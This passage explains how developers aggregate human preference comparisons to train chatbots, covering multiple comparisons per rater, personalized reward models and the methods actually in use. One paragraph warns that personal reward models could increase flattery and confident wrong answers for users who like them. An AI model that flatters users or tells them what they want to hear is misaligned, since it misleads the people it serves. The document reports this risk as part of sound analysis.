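In both populations, the terse answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, and the medium answer beats the detailed one by the same margin. If each rater makes only one comparison, it is impossible to tell the two populations apart, even with millions of raters. Yet the medium answer is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of 40% of people in the second.

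A second comparison from each rater distinguishes the two populations. In the first, everyone who prefers terse to medium also prefers medium to detailed, while in the second only a third do. The company loses this link between a rater's answers when it stores each choice without recording who made it.

A second comparison can also help show how strongly raters feel. An even split could mean that nobody cares, or that half the raters strongly prefer one response and half the other. Raters who don't care will give unrelated answers to two similar questions, while committed raters will give consistent ones. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how common each type of rater is. The company can then try to maximize any measure of welfare it chooses, including ones that favor equality. For example,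 a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, but a company might reasonably prefer the first.

Collecting several comparisons from each rater helps only if the training method uses the links between those comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard training and Nash learning have the same lower limit on distortion however many comparisons each rater makes, because both methods discard those links. Asking raters to choose the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to decide, can also reveal more about their preferences than a single comparison does.

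### A reward model for each user

Personalization avoids the conflict by giving terse answers to the people who want them and detailed answers to everyone else. If it worked perfectly, it would satisfy all the users in the example, compared with 60% when the model is always terse.

No company could collect enough comparisons to train a separate reward model for every user from scratch. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes methods that learn a few common dimensions of taste from everyone's data, then estimate where each user falls on them from a handful of choices. Simple tastes can be learned from very few comparisons. If a user picks their preferred length 80% of the time, three comparisons between terse and detailed answers correctly identify that preference about 90% of the time. More complicated tastes take more data, such as when a user wants a terse answer about train times but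 a detailed one about a medical test.

According to the survey, personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It could also increase flattery. People who dislike being flattered lower the score of flattering responses in a shared reward model, but they have no effect on a personal reward model for someone who enjoys flattery. Similarly, a user who likes confident wrong answers would get more of them, with no other raters to outvote that user. One way to limit these effects is to personalize length and tone but use a shared standard for accuracy and safety.

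### What developers use

Majority labels are the only one of these alternatives to standard training that developers are widely known to use. For the 60/40 population, a model trained on them gives everyone the terse answer.

Companies also personalize their chatbots, but not necessarily with personal reward models. ChatGPT's memory, for example, can change a response without retraining by giving the model information from earlier conversations. There is no clear public evidence that a company has trained a released chatbot with the sign estimator, maximin training, population-proportional alignment or a calibrated ensemble. Cost may be one reason, since several of these methods need more judgments per pair or more comparisons per rater. Another may be that companies often compare models by win rate, which proportional methods tend to lower.
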